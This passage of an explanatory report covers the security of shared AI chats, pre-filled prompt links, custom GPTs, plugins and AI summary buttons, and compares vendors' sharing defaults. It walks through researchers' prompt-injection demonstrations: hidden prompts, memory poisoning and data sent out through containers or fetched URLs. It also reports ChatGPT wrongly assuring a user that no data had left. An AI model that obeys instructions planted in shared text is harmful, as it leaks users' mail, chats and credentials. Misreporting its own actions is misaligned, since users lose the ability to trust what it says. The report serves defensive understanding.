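which passes 78 percent at the eighth attempt and comes extremely close to 100 percent long before the 200th. The measured figure rose much more slowly. Some attacks or tasks must therefore have been far easier than others, and some withstood nearly everything. For an attacker, finding a weak spot matters more than sheer persistence. For Ana's brother, who replies once, the relevant number is closer to the single-attempt rate, unless the author of the chat has already done the searching.

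Resistance has been improving. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark run by an outside company, Gray Swan. The result is encouraging, but it compares models on one benchmark and doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed in a user's own account. All these figures are also for models that now have successors, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, both from September.

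None of the reported results is identified as coming from a test with an inherited chat. TechRepublic lists emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses as carriers for indirect attacks. The figures for those attacks would be a fair guide if a model treats a stranger's earlier messages as being as untrusted as a stranger's web page, but it might follow instructions in them more often if it treats them as the user's own words. Testers could check this fairly easily by placing the same harmless instruction in a web page, a copied conversation and the user's own message, and comparing how often the model follows it.

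OpenAI does not expect better training to end prompt injection. In December 2025, a month after calling the problem unsolved, it wrote in a post on protecting its Atlas browser that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams and social engineering. In the same post, OpenAI describes finding a new class of attacks through its own automated testing and then training a new version of the browser's agent to resist them. Fortune quotes the "unlikely" statement along with the company's admission that agent mode in Atlas "expands the security threat surface".

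Banks can't prevent every customer from believing a fraudster, so they also limit transfers and ask for confirmation. An assistant can have similar limits. The comparison with scams is imperfect, though, because a scam victim takes part in the conversation, while the victim in Check Point's demonstration didn't know that anyone had made a request.

### Approval before an app is used

ChatGPT has a setting that controls when it must ask before using a connected app. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four options, though not every account or app offers all of them. The options' names are a little misleading for someone worried about theft, because people tend to assume reading is safe, but the harm in Check Point's demonstration came from reading mail.

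| Setting | Reading email | Sending email |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks first | Asks first |
| Allow read actions | Goes ahead | Asks first |
| Allow low-risk actions | Goes ahead if ChatGPT rates the action low-risk | May ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, where the app supports it |

"Allow low-risk actions" applies unless another setting or policy overrides it. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending messages, deleting files, making purchases and sharing sensitive information, but not reading a mailbox. If someone has never opened this menu, ChatGPT may therefore read their email without asking first.

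eSecurity Planet recommends the "Always ask" option, which should have stopped the demonstrated attack if it works as OpenAI describes. ChatGPT would have had to show the victim a card naming Gmail and the proposed action before it read anything. Press coverage doesn't include the test account's setting, so nobody has shown publicly that the option would have stopped the attack.

The card is most useful when the request doesn't fit the conversation. Ana's brother has asked how long a landlord may keep a deposit, so a request to read his Gmail would look odd. If he had asked ChatGPT to find the landlord's last email, he would expect a Gmail request and would probably approve it. A planted instruction that acted at that moment could be much harder to notice, especially if the card described the action in general terms.

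Repeated questions also wear people down. The card may offer to allow future low-risk actions or, on some personal accounts, all future supported actions. OpenAI attaches this permission to the connected account, so permission given in a chat the user wrote can still apply when the user later replies to a stranger's conversation. Users can set different rules for different accounts, such as having ChatGPT always ask about email but letting it read a calendar without asking.

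Approval covers only what passes through connected apps. In the demonstration, it could have stopped ChatGPT from fetching the mail, but not from sending out the result, which left through a container rather than an app. If the attacker had wanted something the victim had typed or uploaded in the conversation, ChatGPT would not have needed an app and so would not have asked for approval.

At work, an administrator may make some of these choices. According to OpenAI, the workspace options range from "Always ask" to "Never ask", with settings in between that require approval only for changes or only for actions with a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT. As with personal accounts, these intermediate settings may let an assistant read data without asking. Restrictions on an app's direct actions don't necessarily cover information that the workspace has already copied into ChatGPT to speed up searches.

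Chats shared through workspace links are less likely to contain a stranger's instructions, since only members can open the links. But a colleague can share a chat that began with a stranger's text. Depending on the workspace's settings, an employee may also be able to open a link shared from someone's personal account.

None of these settings reduces what an app can reach. OpenAI explains in its general guide to connected apps that they affect only when ChatGPT asks for permission, and that the way to remove an app's access is to disconnect it. If Ana's brother rarely uses ChatGPT with his email, disconnecting Gmail protects his mailbox better than any permission prompt he might answer in a hurry.

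## Assessing chats, prompts and assistants that pass between users

Shared chats are only one way for a stranger's text to reach the assistant that Ana's brother uses. Suppose the tenants' forum also recommends a link that opens ChatGPT with a question about deposits already typed in, a custom GPT that gives advice on leases, and an article with a "Summarize with AI" button. Each of these lets someone else write part of what his assistant reads, so he can judge them all by asking the same questions.

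### Five questions

The simplest threat model for an AI assistant has one user, one company and an outside attacker. The attacker tries to guess the user's password, break into the company's servers or intercept the connection, and the company uses login checks and encryption to defend against these attacks.

That picture leaves out a user who writes something for another user to open. This writer may be an ordinary customer with their own account. They don't need to break in, because the recipient brings the text inside by clicking or replying. The login check correctly confirms that the recipient is signed in, and the assistant then uses the recipient's permissions to act on words the recipient didn't write. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it holds authority from one person and uses it for another.

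So there are five things to ask about anything that one user makes and another opens in an assistant:

1. Who wrote it, and can they change it later?
2. What can the recipient see before the model acts?
3. What does the model read?
4. Whose permissions does the model act with?
5. Does the effect outlast the session?

The last question is the easiest to overlook for the deposit chat that Ana's brother continued. If he returns to the chat next month, his copy will still contain the stranger's text.

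The answers are most useful when compared with each other. The author can hide an instruction if the model reads text that the recipient can't see, and has a reason to do so if the model can access the recipient's accounts and the author can't.

### Links with a prompt inside

A pre-filled prompt link carries its prompt in the web address. According to Microsoft (2026), Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok support these links. A teacher could use one to start a whole class on the same question. The company that runs the assistant decides whether the prompt stays in the text box until the user sends it or goes to the model immediately.

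Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), an advisory from a security company, explains that in early 2025 a link to ChatGPT could contain a prompt, which ChatGPT submitted as soon as a victim clicked the link. In one example, the prompt told ChatGPT to give the same one-word answer from then on and to save that rule in its memory, the feature that carries facts and preferences between conversations. An attacker could also make the prompt look innocent by having it ask for a summary of a web page that contained further instructions.

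The repair took nearly three months. Tenable reported the flaw on April 15, and OpenAI had released a fix to all users by April 30, but Tenable found on May 6 that the problem persisted. On July 11, three days before Tenable planned to publish, OpenAI replied that it had added protections based on a browser header that indicates whether a request came from another website.

Tenable's *HackedGPT*, from November 2025, lists the link as one of seven findings about ChatGPT. OpenAI had patched some of them, but others still worked on GPT-5, then the latest model, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features*. Tenable's GPT-5 demonstrations used web pages, not the link, so they don't show that OpenAI's July fix failed.

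One of those demonstrations is also relevant to shared chats. OpenAI had a separate model read web pages for ChatGPT and, for safety, gave that model no access to the user's memories. Tenable planted text in a blog comment that made the separate model end its summary with an instruction. The instruction then became part of ChatGPT's side of the conversation, and ChatGPT followed it, while a display bug hid it from the user. This is evidence that a model may follow an instruction simply because it is already in the conversation, as a stranger's text is when someone continues a shared chat. OpenAI has since replaced the models that Tenable tested.

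Claude's website already required users to press Enter to run a pre-filled prompt, but Luz (2026) showed in *Claudy Day* that they could not always see what they were sending. Luz, who leads research at Oasis Security, found a way to hide part of the prompt in the text box while still sending it to the model. The hidden part had Claude search the user's earlier conversations for sensitive material and upload the result to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude's code environment blocked most of the internet but allowed connections to Anthropic's servers, so the upload went through. The attack worked in a default session with no connected apps.

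Luz also found that an address on claude.com could forward visitors to any other site. An attacker could have bought a Google advertisement that displayed the genuine domain and sent people to the prepared link. Anthropic had fixed the invisible-text flaw by the time Luz published on March 18, 2026.

In July 2026, Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* described a flaw in Anthropic's desktop app that let one click on a link open the app and send a prompt, without the user pressing Enter. The prompt appeared in the chat afterwards, but the app showed only the opening lines of long messages, so an attacker could hide the rest of the prompt below a harmless request.

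The harm depended on what the user had installed. If the user had added nothing to the app, the attacker could again obtain earlier conversations. If the user had added Anthropic's extension for reading and writing local files, the attacker could end up running code on the user's computer. The planted instruction had no effect until the user asked Claude to write a program later in the same session. Claude then put the attacker's code into the program's file. The user would have expected any permission request at that point and approved it.

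Anthropic fixed the app in version 1.1.2321, which puts the prompt in the text box without submitting it. Oasis Security reports that Anthropic has also dealt with the forwarding address. But Oasis describes the upload through Anthropic's servers in the present tense and mentions no fix, so an attacker who used another flaw to get a hidden prompt to Claude might still be able to send data out this way.

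Microsoft's Copilot had a similar weakness until Microsoft patched it on August 18, 2026. An ordinary link only put the prompt in the text box, but the security company Varonis found an undocumented setting that made the prompt run as the page loaded (*CoSnitch*, 2026). Closing the tab did not stop it. In tests on the personal version of Copilot, a prompt could retrieve a password from an email in a connected Gmail account and send data out by having Copilot fetch a web address that contained the data. Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw in December 2025 and has seen no evidence that anyone used it in an attack.

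These repairs let the recipient decide whether to send the prompt, but that helps only if the text box shows everything the model will receive. Ordinary users will find it hard to check whether a link waits for them to send the prompt or whether the box shows all of it. Someone who wants to use a prompt from a link they don't trust can type their own version into a new chat, which usually takes less time than inspecting the link's address.

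Copying a shared prompt is riskier than retyping it. Check Point Research warns that people routinely paste prompts from websites that promise better results, and that an attacker could advertise a malicious prompt as a way to unlock paid features. The recipient would then expect strange-looking text and might not question it.

### Custom GPTs and their successors

A custom GPT is designed to hide more than a link does. Visitors see its name, description and suggested questions. Its builder also writes instructions that apply to every conversation, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, but visitors aren't meant to see them. The builder can edit the instructions at any time, so a GPT that a friend recommended last month may behave differently today.

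In March 2026, Check Point Research described a test GPT that acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded a file of lab results, described some symptoms and received an ordinary-looking assessment. This normal use was enough to send the patient's name and the assessment to the researchers' server. The data left through the path out of ChatGPT's containers that OpenAI closed on February 20.

When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT confidently said it had not. The model operated as though its container could not send anything out, so it did not detect the transfer. Asking an assistant whether it is leaking data is therefore a poor test.

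OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* states that builders cannot view users' conversations. Check Point's demonstration didn't need that access, because the instructions made the model pick out the valuable parts of a conversation and send them.

Unlike shared chats and links, custom GPTs don't use saved memory or earlier conversations, so a malicious builder has less to collect. Two features can weaken this protection. If the builder has enabled apps, the GPT can use those the user has connected, although ChatGPT may ask for confirmation first. On the web, a user can also bring a GPT into an existing chat. The chat keeps its context, so the GPT can presumably read what the user typed before adding it.

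OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs, with a standard date of December 11, 2026, and no longer lets personal accounts create them. Public GPTs made in the affected business workspaces will also become unavailable, even to people who open them from a personal account, according to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*. Google will start retiring Gems in March 2027, according to Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*.

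OpenAI's replacement is the plugin, which can combine written instructions, called skills, with connected apps. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* explains that people must install a shared plugin before using it and complete any authorisation its apps require. These steps give the recipient more chances to refuse. New workspace plugins are private by default.

ChatGPT uses an installed plugin automatically whenever it seems relevant, while a GPT has no effect until somebody opens it or calls it into a chat. Bad instructions in a plugin could therefore affect an unrelated conversation weeks after the user installed the plugin. Some plugins carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which means OpenAI has reviewed them for quality, reliability and usefulness. OpenAI cautions that the badge does not replace an organisation's own security review.

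### Summary buttons and memory

A "Summarize with AI" button on a web page is often a pre-filled prompt link. The visitor expects a summary of the article, but Microsoft reported in February 2026 that some companies had also used the prompt to ask the assistant to remember them as a trusted source or recommend them in future.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in emailed links. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts tried to store whole passages of marketing copy. A free software package supplied ready-made code for the buttons, so a company could add one without knowing much about prompt injection.

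Microsoft counted attempts without measuring how many succeeded. It illustrated the method with an invented website, which an assistant saved to its memories as a trusted source. But it notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour previously reported in Copilot no longer occurred. It is also unclear how often the prompts ran by themselves, because Microsoft says in one place that they execute automatically and in another that they fill in the text box.

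Microsoft also did not measure whether a saved memory changes later recommendations. Its most alarming example, an executive who signs a contract worth millions on the advice of a manipulated assistant, is fictional. A single saved sentence calling a company a trusted source might change an answer only slightly, or only when the question is close to the company's business. The companies evidently thought it was worth trying, though, and even a small change could be valuable to a business and very hard for a customer to notice.

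Other researchers have shown that an attacker can use memory for more harmful purposes than advertising. In one of Tenable's demonstrations, a planted memory made ChatGPT leak private information with every later response. Varonis found that when Copilot summarised a prepared web page, the page could write to Copilot's memory of the user while the user received a normal summary. The memory remained until the user deleted it, even after password changes.

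*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) sorts attacks on memory into six classes. In one example, a web page leads an assistant to record that its user prefers to skip an extra login check. In another, a document contains a request that takes effect only if the user answers a question with a word such as "yes". The user thinks they are agreeing to something in the conversation, but the assistant saves an exemption they don't know about, so asking for consent gives little protection in such cases.

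OpenAI says that, as a safeguard, certain app calls and connected content can block ChatGPT from saving new memories. But the assistant treats a prompt that arrives through a link as the user's own message, and users can ask it to remember things.

### The carriers side by side

In every row of the table, the assistant uses the recipient's permissions to act on text that someone else wrote. Its access also depends on the product and the recipient's settings.

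| Carrier | What the recipient can see first | What the model reads | What it may reach | Can the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared chat, once the recipient replies | The chat, which may be long | The whole chat and the reply | Connected apps, uploaded files, sometimes earlier chats | Yes, the copy stays in the recipient's history |
| Pasted prompt | The full text, if they read it | The prompt | The same | Through that chat, and longer if it changes memory |
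| Pre-filled link that waits | The text box, which has not always shown everything | The prompt and any page it names | Earlier chats, memory, connected apps | Yes, if it changes memory |
| Pre-filled link that sends itself | Nothing, unless they inspect the address | The prompt and any page it names | Earlier chats, memory, connected apps | Yes, if it changes memory |
| Custom GPT | Name, description, suggested questions | The builder's instructions and files, and the chat | Connected apps if the builder enabled them, but not memory or earlier chats | Only when the recipient uses the GPT again |
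| Plugin | Description, skills and apps | The skills, when they seem relevant | Apps the recipient has authorised | Yes, while it stays installed |
| Summary button | The label, and sometimes the prompt | The prompt and the article | Earlier chats, memory, connected apps | Yes, if it changes memory |

A carrier can be worse in one column and better in another. A patient reader can see everything in a pasted prompt, but the assistant treats it as the reader's own words. Users can't see any of a custom GPT's instructions, but the GPT can't search their old chats. Someone with years of private conversations in ChatGPT and no connected apps might reasonably worry more about links than about GPTs.

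### One link, three people

Suppose the forum's link about deposits contains an invisible request to collect whatever the assistant knows about the user's money and housing and send it to the link's author. Suppose also that the assistant answers people without accounts and still has flaws like those Luz and Varonis found, that keep the request hidden and let the data out. Three people click the link and send the prompt.

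The first is a neighbour without an account, so the assistant has no earlier chats, memory or apps to search. The author can still learn what the neighbour types after opening the link, perhaps the size of the deposit and the name of the landlord. The hidden text could also steer the answer towards a claims company. The neighbour can limit these losses by typing little.

Ana is signed in and has 200 saved chats, including ones about her lease and her debts. Whoever wrote the link doesn't know that she exists or what she has discussed, but hardly needs to. Luz points out that an attacker can have the assistant build a profile from earlier conversations, or leave it to the assistant to decide what is sensitive. The link could expose things Ana typed a year ago even if she types nothing now. If its text also changes the assistant's memory of her, it could affect the advice she gets next month.

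Her brother has about as many chats, plus a connected Gmail account with 10,000 messages, including letters from his bank and password reset links. A working reset link could let the author into an account unrelated to the assistant. The mailbox also contains other people's secrets, so friends who never clicked anything could lose privacy too.

The author wrote one link and did no extra work to put more data at risk. The neighbour risked a few sentences, Ana risked 200 conversations, and her brother risked those plus 10,000 emails. The likely loss may grow more slowly than the possible loss, since reading email adds a step at which the attack can fail. If Ana's brother had chosen "Always ask", the assistant should have asked for permission before opening his email.

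Disconnecting Gmail might not remove everything ChatGPT learned from his email either. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, if memory is on, ChatGPT may remember relevant information it found through an app, unless the app or source prevents this.

The example also shows why having a friend try a link first doesn't help much. If the friend opens it from an empty account, the hidden request finds nothing and the answer about deposits looks fine. But an attacker may be able to choose recipients with more to lose. Luz notes that Google's advertising tools can target ads at an industry, a place or a list of email addresses.

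### How much of this is ordinary phishing?

These attacks have much in common with the bad links people have been clicking for decades, even though the target is now an assistant. The attacker still needs a lure and a click, and often a trusted domain or a paid advertisement. Misusing a signed-in account also has a precedent in cross-site request forgery, in which a link or page makes the victim's browser send a command to a website where they are already logged in. The browser header in OpenAI's 2025 repair is a common defence against that attack. Oasis Security concedes that the danger of its desktop finding "is not novelty", and Microsoft compares the summary buttons to adware and to manipulating search rankings.

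People learn to check the address and be careful where they log in because the usual phishing page is an imitation that collects a password. Someone who follows that advice perfectly can still lose data through a pre-filled prompt link, because the address is genuine and the recipient is already logged in, so nobody asks for a password.

A forged request in the older attack also does one fixed thing, such as changing an account's email address, and the attacker must know how the website handles it. A prompt can describe the goal in ordinary language and leave the assistant to find the material, choose what is valuable and summarise it. Websites can reliably reject forged requests, but there is no comparably reliable way to determine whether a sentence in a conversation expresses what the user wants.

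Recovery also differs from recovery after phishing. Changing a stolen password shuts out many phishers, but it does not remove a false memory or an installed plugin. The recipient has to find and remove them, and may not know they are there.

The sceptic is more convincing about priorities. The data thefts that Tenable, Luz, Check Point and Varonis describe were researchers' demonstrations, and the summary buttons came from businesses that wanted recommendations. But the fake downloads and pasted commands on shared AI pages have already infected people's computers. Ana's brother should learn not to run commands from a web page before he worries about invisible prompts.

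## Choosing sharing defaults

Ana wanted one person to read her chat about the lease, but in ChatGPT's share window she could only create a link that anyone could open. OpenAI had already made much of the decision for her by setting the sharing default, which determines who can see, find and keep a shared chat if the user changes no setting.

A company that offers sharing has to answer about eight such questions. Some answers protect either the author or the reader, but only a few protect both.

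### Who may open the link

In a help article updated in early December 2026, OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT links have no "recipient-by-recipient access controls". OpenAI described the same gap in its June FAQ.

Open links are useful because readers don't need an account, and OpenAI suggests them for contractors and clients outside the author's organisation. If Ana had used Claude's default, an email invitation, her brother would have had to sign up with Anthropic to read one answer about a lease. He would also have had to use the exact address she invited. Anthropic says that signing in through a Google account with a different address brings up the message "You need access".

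Invitations protect authors because forwarding the email doesn't give anyone else access. They also protect readers. The people who advertised malicious Claude chats needed strangers to open them, and strangers couldn't have opened an invitation-only page. Attackers with a personal account can still choose a public link, so the new default doesn't stop them. Invitations can also be a nuisance because they arrive in a genuine email from Anthropic. The company limits how many people a user can invite in a day. Someone who receives an unwanted invitation to an artifact can report it, and the sender can't invite them by email again, according to Anthropic's *Share artifacts*.

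Microsoft has chosen something in between. It says that anyone who has a link from a personal Copilot account can open it, but only after signing in with a Microsoft account. This wouldn't stop Ana's landlord, who could sign in too, but it should stop most crawlers and web archives, which have no account. However, on another help page, Microsoft warns that "anyone with the link" can open a shared chat and doesn't mention signing in. *Chatbot Confessions* also collected Copilot chats in August 2025, so the sign-in rule is probably newer than that or doesn't cover every link.

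Limiting a shared chat to named readers seems the better default, mainly because sharing too narrowly is easier to notice than sharing too widely. A friend who can't open the chat will soon say so, but the person who shared it may never find out who else read it.

### Snapshot or live chat

A live link shows collaborators the current version, including any corrections the author has made, while a snapshot lets the author know exactly what other people can see. In a forum discussion of a proposal for Gemini, *Adaptive Sharing & Access Requests for Gemini Chats*, one participant worries that people would forget about live links they had shared and expose later prompts.

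A visible reminder would help users who forget that they have shared a conversation. Mistral AI says its chatbot shows a small orange indicator beside the Share button of any shared conversation.

Readers have a different reason to prefer a fixed page. If the page can be edited, the author can change it after a friend or a security scanner has checked it. Snapshots only partly solve this, because ChatGPT and Claude both let the author replace a snapshot while keeping the same address. If the page showed the date of its last change, readers could see that this had happened.

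According to Anthropic, each time Claude publishes an artifact from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, the page gets a new version, and the author can choose to always share the latest version or pick one for viewers to see. This works well for a status board or a report. A snapshot is still safer for a private conversation, because people may type in personal details, such as their debts, that they don't mean to share.

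### Search listing

Listing shared chats in search results would help people find good answers to questions others have already asked, which is why OpenAI tried it. But authors who meant to share a chat with one person gain nothing from its appearing on Google, and those who want an audience can post the link themselves. Keeping chats out of search unless the author publishes them in a separate step therefore has little downside.

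Google's separate "Public" level for Gems handles this better than an extra checkbox in a share window could, because the author chooses between audiences.

Noindex does little for readers, since most victims of the malware campaigns arrived through paid advertisements.

### Expiry

Shared links accumulate unless they expire or someone deletes them. If Ana shares one chat a week and never deletes a link, after three years she would have about 156 working links on a service without expiry. She would have about 26 if links lasted six months and about four if they lasted 30 days, few enough that she would probably remember what was in them.

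ChatGPT's shared links don't expire, and OpenAI tells users to delete those they no longer need. Google says it deletes public Gemini links after six months by default, or earlier if any part of the chat disappears from the user's activity. DuckDuckGo says all Duck.ai links expire after 30 days.

The main argument against expiry is that people use links as references. OpenAI's FAQ recommends shared links for returning to a conversation later, and an expired link in a footnote or project file is useless. A default time limit that the author can extend would let people keep the links they rely on, while links they have forgotten would expire without any loss to them.

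Link expiry doesn't delete copies that other people have already made. It also does little to protect readers from attackers' pages. Huntress notes that these pages may last only hours or days before the provider removes them, so a 30-day limit would come too late.

### The author's name and files

Showing the sharer's name lets readers know whom to ask about the chat or hold responsible for it, but it also ties everything in the chat to that person. ChatGPT leaves the name out by default, though OpenAI warns that some older kinds of link may show it. Google doesn't add a name to Gemini's public links. In Claude, invited readers can see who shared the chat.

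The "Apple Support" chats showed that a name proves little when users can type whatever they like. An email address that the service has verified is better evidence, and Anthropic's invitations to artifacts include the sender's address. This suggests handling the author's identity differently for invited readers and the public. Invited readers usually know the author already and benefit from confirmation, while a name on a public page gives strangers information that is either private or possibly false.

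Claude Code's artifacts come close to this arrangement. According to Anthropic, signed-in colleagues see the author's name, while people outside the organisation see the notice about unverified content instead.

Sharing uploaded files involves a similar trade-off. Ana's question about clause 14 makes little sense without the lease, but the lease contains her signature and her landlord's address. Claude's snapshots omit files when shared with outsiders but may include them when shared with colleagues.

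If someone on a Team or Enterprise plan shares an older type of artifact that they made in a chat, viewers also get access to the files attached to that chat. An employee who shares a harmless-looking chart could give colleagues the payroll spreadsheet behind it. Anthropic warns about this in its help article, but it would be safer to leave the files out until the author selects them.

Leaving files out also protects readers from harmful files. For newer artifacts, Anthropic checks uploaded files, and an artifact can't have an open link until every file passes.

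### Whether readers may continue

Google's *Share chats, canvases, and generated media from the Gemini app* (2026) promotes sharing at work partly as a way to "build on top of what others have created". This helps a class or a project team, but it also means that a stranger's messages reach an assistant that may have access to the reader's email.

Anthropic doesn't let people continue shared Claude chats, which prevents attacks that depend on doing so. A reader can still copy the conversation into a new chat, but it then enters as pasted text, which they have at least had a chance to look at.

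Services could also let an assistant read shared material while treating it as untrusted. When someone asks Claude Code to read another person's artifact, Claude normally gets a summary that is supposed to report any instructions on the page instead of passing them on. Claude Code also asks the user before reading a public artifact from another organisation. Anthropic gives no figures for how well this works, and Tenable showed with ChatGPT that a summary can carry an instruction. Still, a similar approach to continued chats would let Ana's brother use the dates in her lease without inheriting her requests.

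OpenAI, by contrast, has extended sharing to scheduled tasks, which are instructions that ChatGPT carries out at set times or when some event occurs. A recipient who schedules a shared task gets a separate copy, which runs with the recipient's own connected apps. OpenAI says that the link shows the full instructions and that nothing runs until the recipient signs in and schedules the task. These precautions are sensible, but a recipient who reads carelessly could approve a stranger's instructions once and have them run every morning.

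### Scanning for abuse

Trend Micro recommended that Anthropic look for shared chats that people reach through paid advertisements and that contain terminal commands, download instructions or other signs of ClickFix.

The second part of that recommendation matters a good deal. Suppose a service hosts a million shared chats, of which 50,000 contain a command for a good reason and 100 contain a malicious one. If the service blocks every chat with a command, the malicious proportion of what it blocks is

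100 ÷ 50,100 ≈ 0.2 percent.

Programmers would be angry. Suppose advertisements lead to all 100 malicious chats but only 20 of the honest ones. If the service blocks only chats that meet both conditions, 100 of the 120 blocked chats are malicious, or about 83 percent. These numbers are invented, but hardly anyone buys an advertisement to share a coding answer with a friend.

A service can often tell when a visitor has come from an ad. The addresses that Trend Micro collected contained codes that Google adds when someone clicks an ad. Advertisers can turn this tagging off, so Google is better placed to check. It could refuse ads that lead to shared chats, or at least verify them more strictly, as Trend Micro suggested.

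Scanning shared chats reduces privacy, though only slightly where the company already stores them in readable form. Duck.ai can't scan its shared chats, because the encryption that protects users' privacy also prevents the company from reading chats meant to deceive people.

Anthropic hasn't announced that the protections it was adding after Trend Micro's report are in place. Its *Release notes*, which run to November 12, 2026, list a scanner for third-party skills and plugins on Enterprise plans but nothing similar for shared chats. The protections may still exist, because companies often keep such measures quiet so that attackers can't work around them. The July campaign doesn't show whether they do, because it used an artifact rather than a shared chat.

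Claude's default is now to share chats by email invitation. The change probably came after July 2026, when people sharing a chat still saw a message that "anyone with the link" could view it. Anthropic's release notes don't mention the change, and its help pages give neither a date nor a reason for it. Anthropic's general help article on sharing still describes the old window, where pressing Share creates a link that anyone can open. It is unclear whether Anthropic was responding to the indexing, the malware or something else.

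### What a label can do

Claude's artifacts carry an accurate notice, "Content is user-generated and unverified". Huntress calls it a "generic disclaimer" and reports that Anthropic doesn't otherwise vet what people publish there. At least some of the July victims downloaded malware from a page that displayed the notice.

Research on browser warnings helps explain why. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people in a laboratory study. Some browsers interrupted participants with an active warning, and 79 percent of those who saw one heeded it. Only one participant heeded the passive warning. The artifact notice is also passive, since visitors can use the page without looking at it.

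Interrupting people on every artifact would probably not work for long, because most artifacts are harmless. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied responses to more than 25 million real browser warnings. People clicked through about a quarter of Chrome's malware and phishing warnings, but about 70 percent of its warnings about faulty site certificates, which often appeared on harmless sites. The warnings also differed in wording and design, so false alarms may explain only part of the gap.

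These findings suggest that a warning that interrupts visitors just before a download is more likely to work than small type in a corner of the page. In July, clicking the download button could have opened a screen that told visitors they were leaving Anthropic's site and showed only the part of the next address that identified its owner. However, both studies are old and concern browsers, and nobody has published a test of such a screen on shared AI pages.

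*Share artifacts* tells users to treat another person's artifact like "a file from an unknown sender". This advice is clearer than Anthropic's label, but someone who arrives from an advertisement is unlikely to have read the article.

### Settings in December 2026

The settings below come from the companies' help pages as of early December 2026, except that the Grok page from xAI (2025) is dated May 12, 2025, and Google's page on personal Gemini links seems to predate its 2026 announcements. "Not documented" means that the company's pages on sharing don't cover the setting. On personal accounts, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all share snapshots. xAI and Perplexity don't explain whether later messages appear.

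| Personal account | Who can open a shared chat | Search engines | Expiry | Author's name | Uploaded files | Can readers continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Anyone with the link | Not meant to list it | None | Hidden by default | Can appear | Yes, in a copy |
| Claude, email invitation (default) | Invited people, signed in | Need a login to read it | 30 days for unopened invitations | Shown | No | No |
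| Claude, public link | Anyone with the link | Noindex | Not documented | Not documented; visible in May 2026 | No | No |
| Gemini | Anyone with the link | Not documented | Six months by default | Not added | Images appear; other files not documented | Yes, except chats with Gems and users under 18 |
| Grok | Anyone with the link | May list it if someone posts the link publicly | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
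| Copilot | Anyone with the link, after signing in; Microsoft's pages conflict | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented for uploads | Yes, in a copy |
| Meta AI | Not documented for links; public posts appear in a feed | Not documented | Not documented | Posts appear on the author's profile | Not documented | Not documented |
| Perplexity | Only the author, until they choose "Anyone with the link" | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Yes, in a new thread |

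According to Perplexity's *What is a Thread?*, a conversation stays private until its author changes the sharing setting, even if the author has already posted the link publicly.

Links shared from workspace accounts usually have a smaller audience by default, and an administrator can often change it. xAI refers its business customers to a separate FAQ, and Meta's page covers only its consumer apps and websites.

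| Workspace account | Starting position | Can outsiders get in? | If an administrator turns sharing off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Members with the link | No | Enterprise and Edu members can't share; effect on old links not documented. Business has no such switch |
| Claude Team and Enterprise | Invited members, or everyone in the organisation if the author chooses | By email invitation, if an administrator allows it | Outsiders lose access |
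| Gemini, through Google Drive | On; follows the organisation's Drive rules | Yes, if Drive files can go outside | Not documented |
| Gemini, public links | Off | Yes, once an administrator turns them on | Old links keep working |
| Copilot | Signed-in members with the link | No | Not documented |
| Perplexity Enterprise | Private until the author shares | Yes, through a public link | Old public links keep working |

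Google's two workplace settings for sharing Gemini chats have opposite defaults. Public links, introduced in March 2026, are off by default, according to Google's *Workspace admins can allow Gemini app conversation sharing for their organizations* (2026). Sharing through Drive, introduced in May, is on by default. Drive lets authors name their readers, and administrators already know its rules, so this default may look safer than it is. A company may have written those rules with brochures and contracts in mind. If it lets employees send documents to clients, it now also lets them send chats, in which people tend to think aloud about things they would never put in a document.

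The last column shows that turning sharing off doesn't always close existing links, which would worry an administrator who has just discovered a leak. Google's *Turn Conversation sharing on or off* warns that earlier links stay open until someone deletes them in the Gemini app, and Perplexity's *Enterprise Security Hub Settings* describes the same behaviour. This avoids breaking links that people rely on, but someone who turns sharing off in an emergency presumably wants existing links to stop working too. Anthropic is stricter about chats shared outside the organisation. Turning that setting off ends outsiders' access, and turning it on again doesn't restore it.

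Personal settings can be misleading in the same way. Locking a ChatGPT conversation doesn't disable its shared link. On Claude's individual paid plans, changing an artifact's access to "Only you" doesn't remove people the author invited by email.

### Meta AI's public feed

Meta went furthest towards making conversations public. Its AI app launched in April 2025 with a feed called Discover, which displayed other people's conversations and generated images. Users published a conversation by tapping "Share" and then a second button, and many didn't realise they were making it public, according to TechRadar's *I don't like the idea of my conversations with Meta AI*.

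Some of the conversations included embarrassing or sensitive details. 404 Media could easily connect nearly all the ones it examined to real people, because users logged in to the app with their Facebook or Instagram accounts. The feed therefore exposed users' identities more than an anonymous ChatGPT link does, since a stranger who opens that link has to work out who wrote the conversation.

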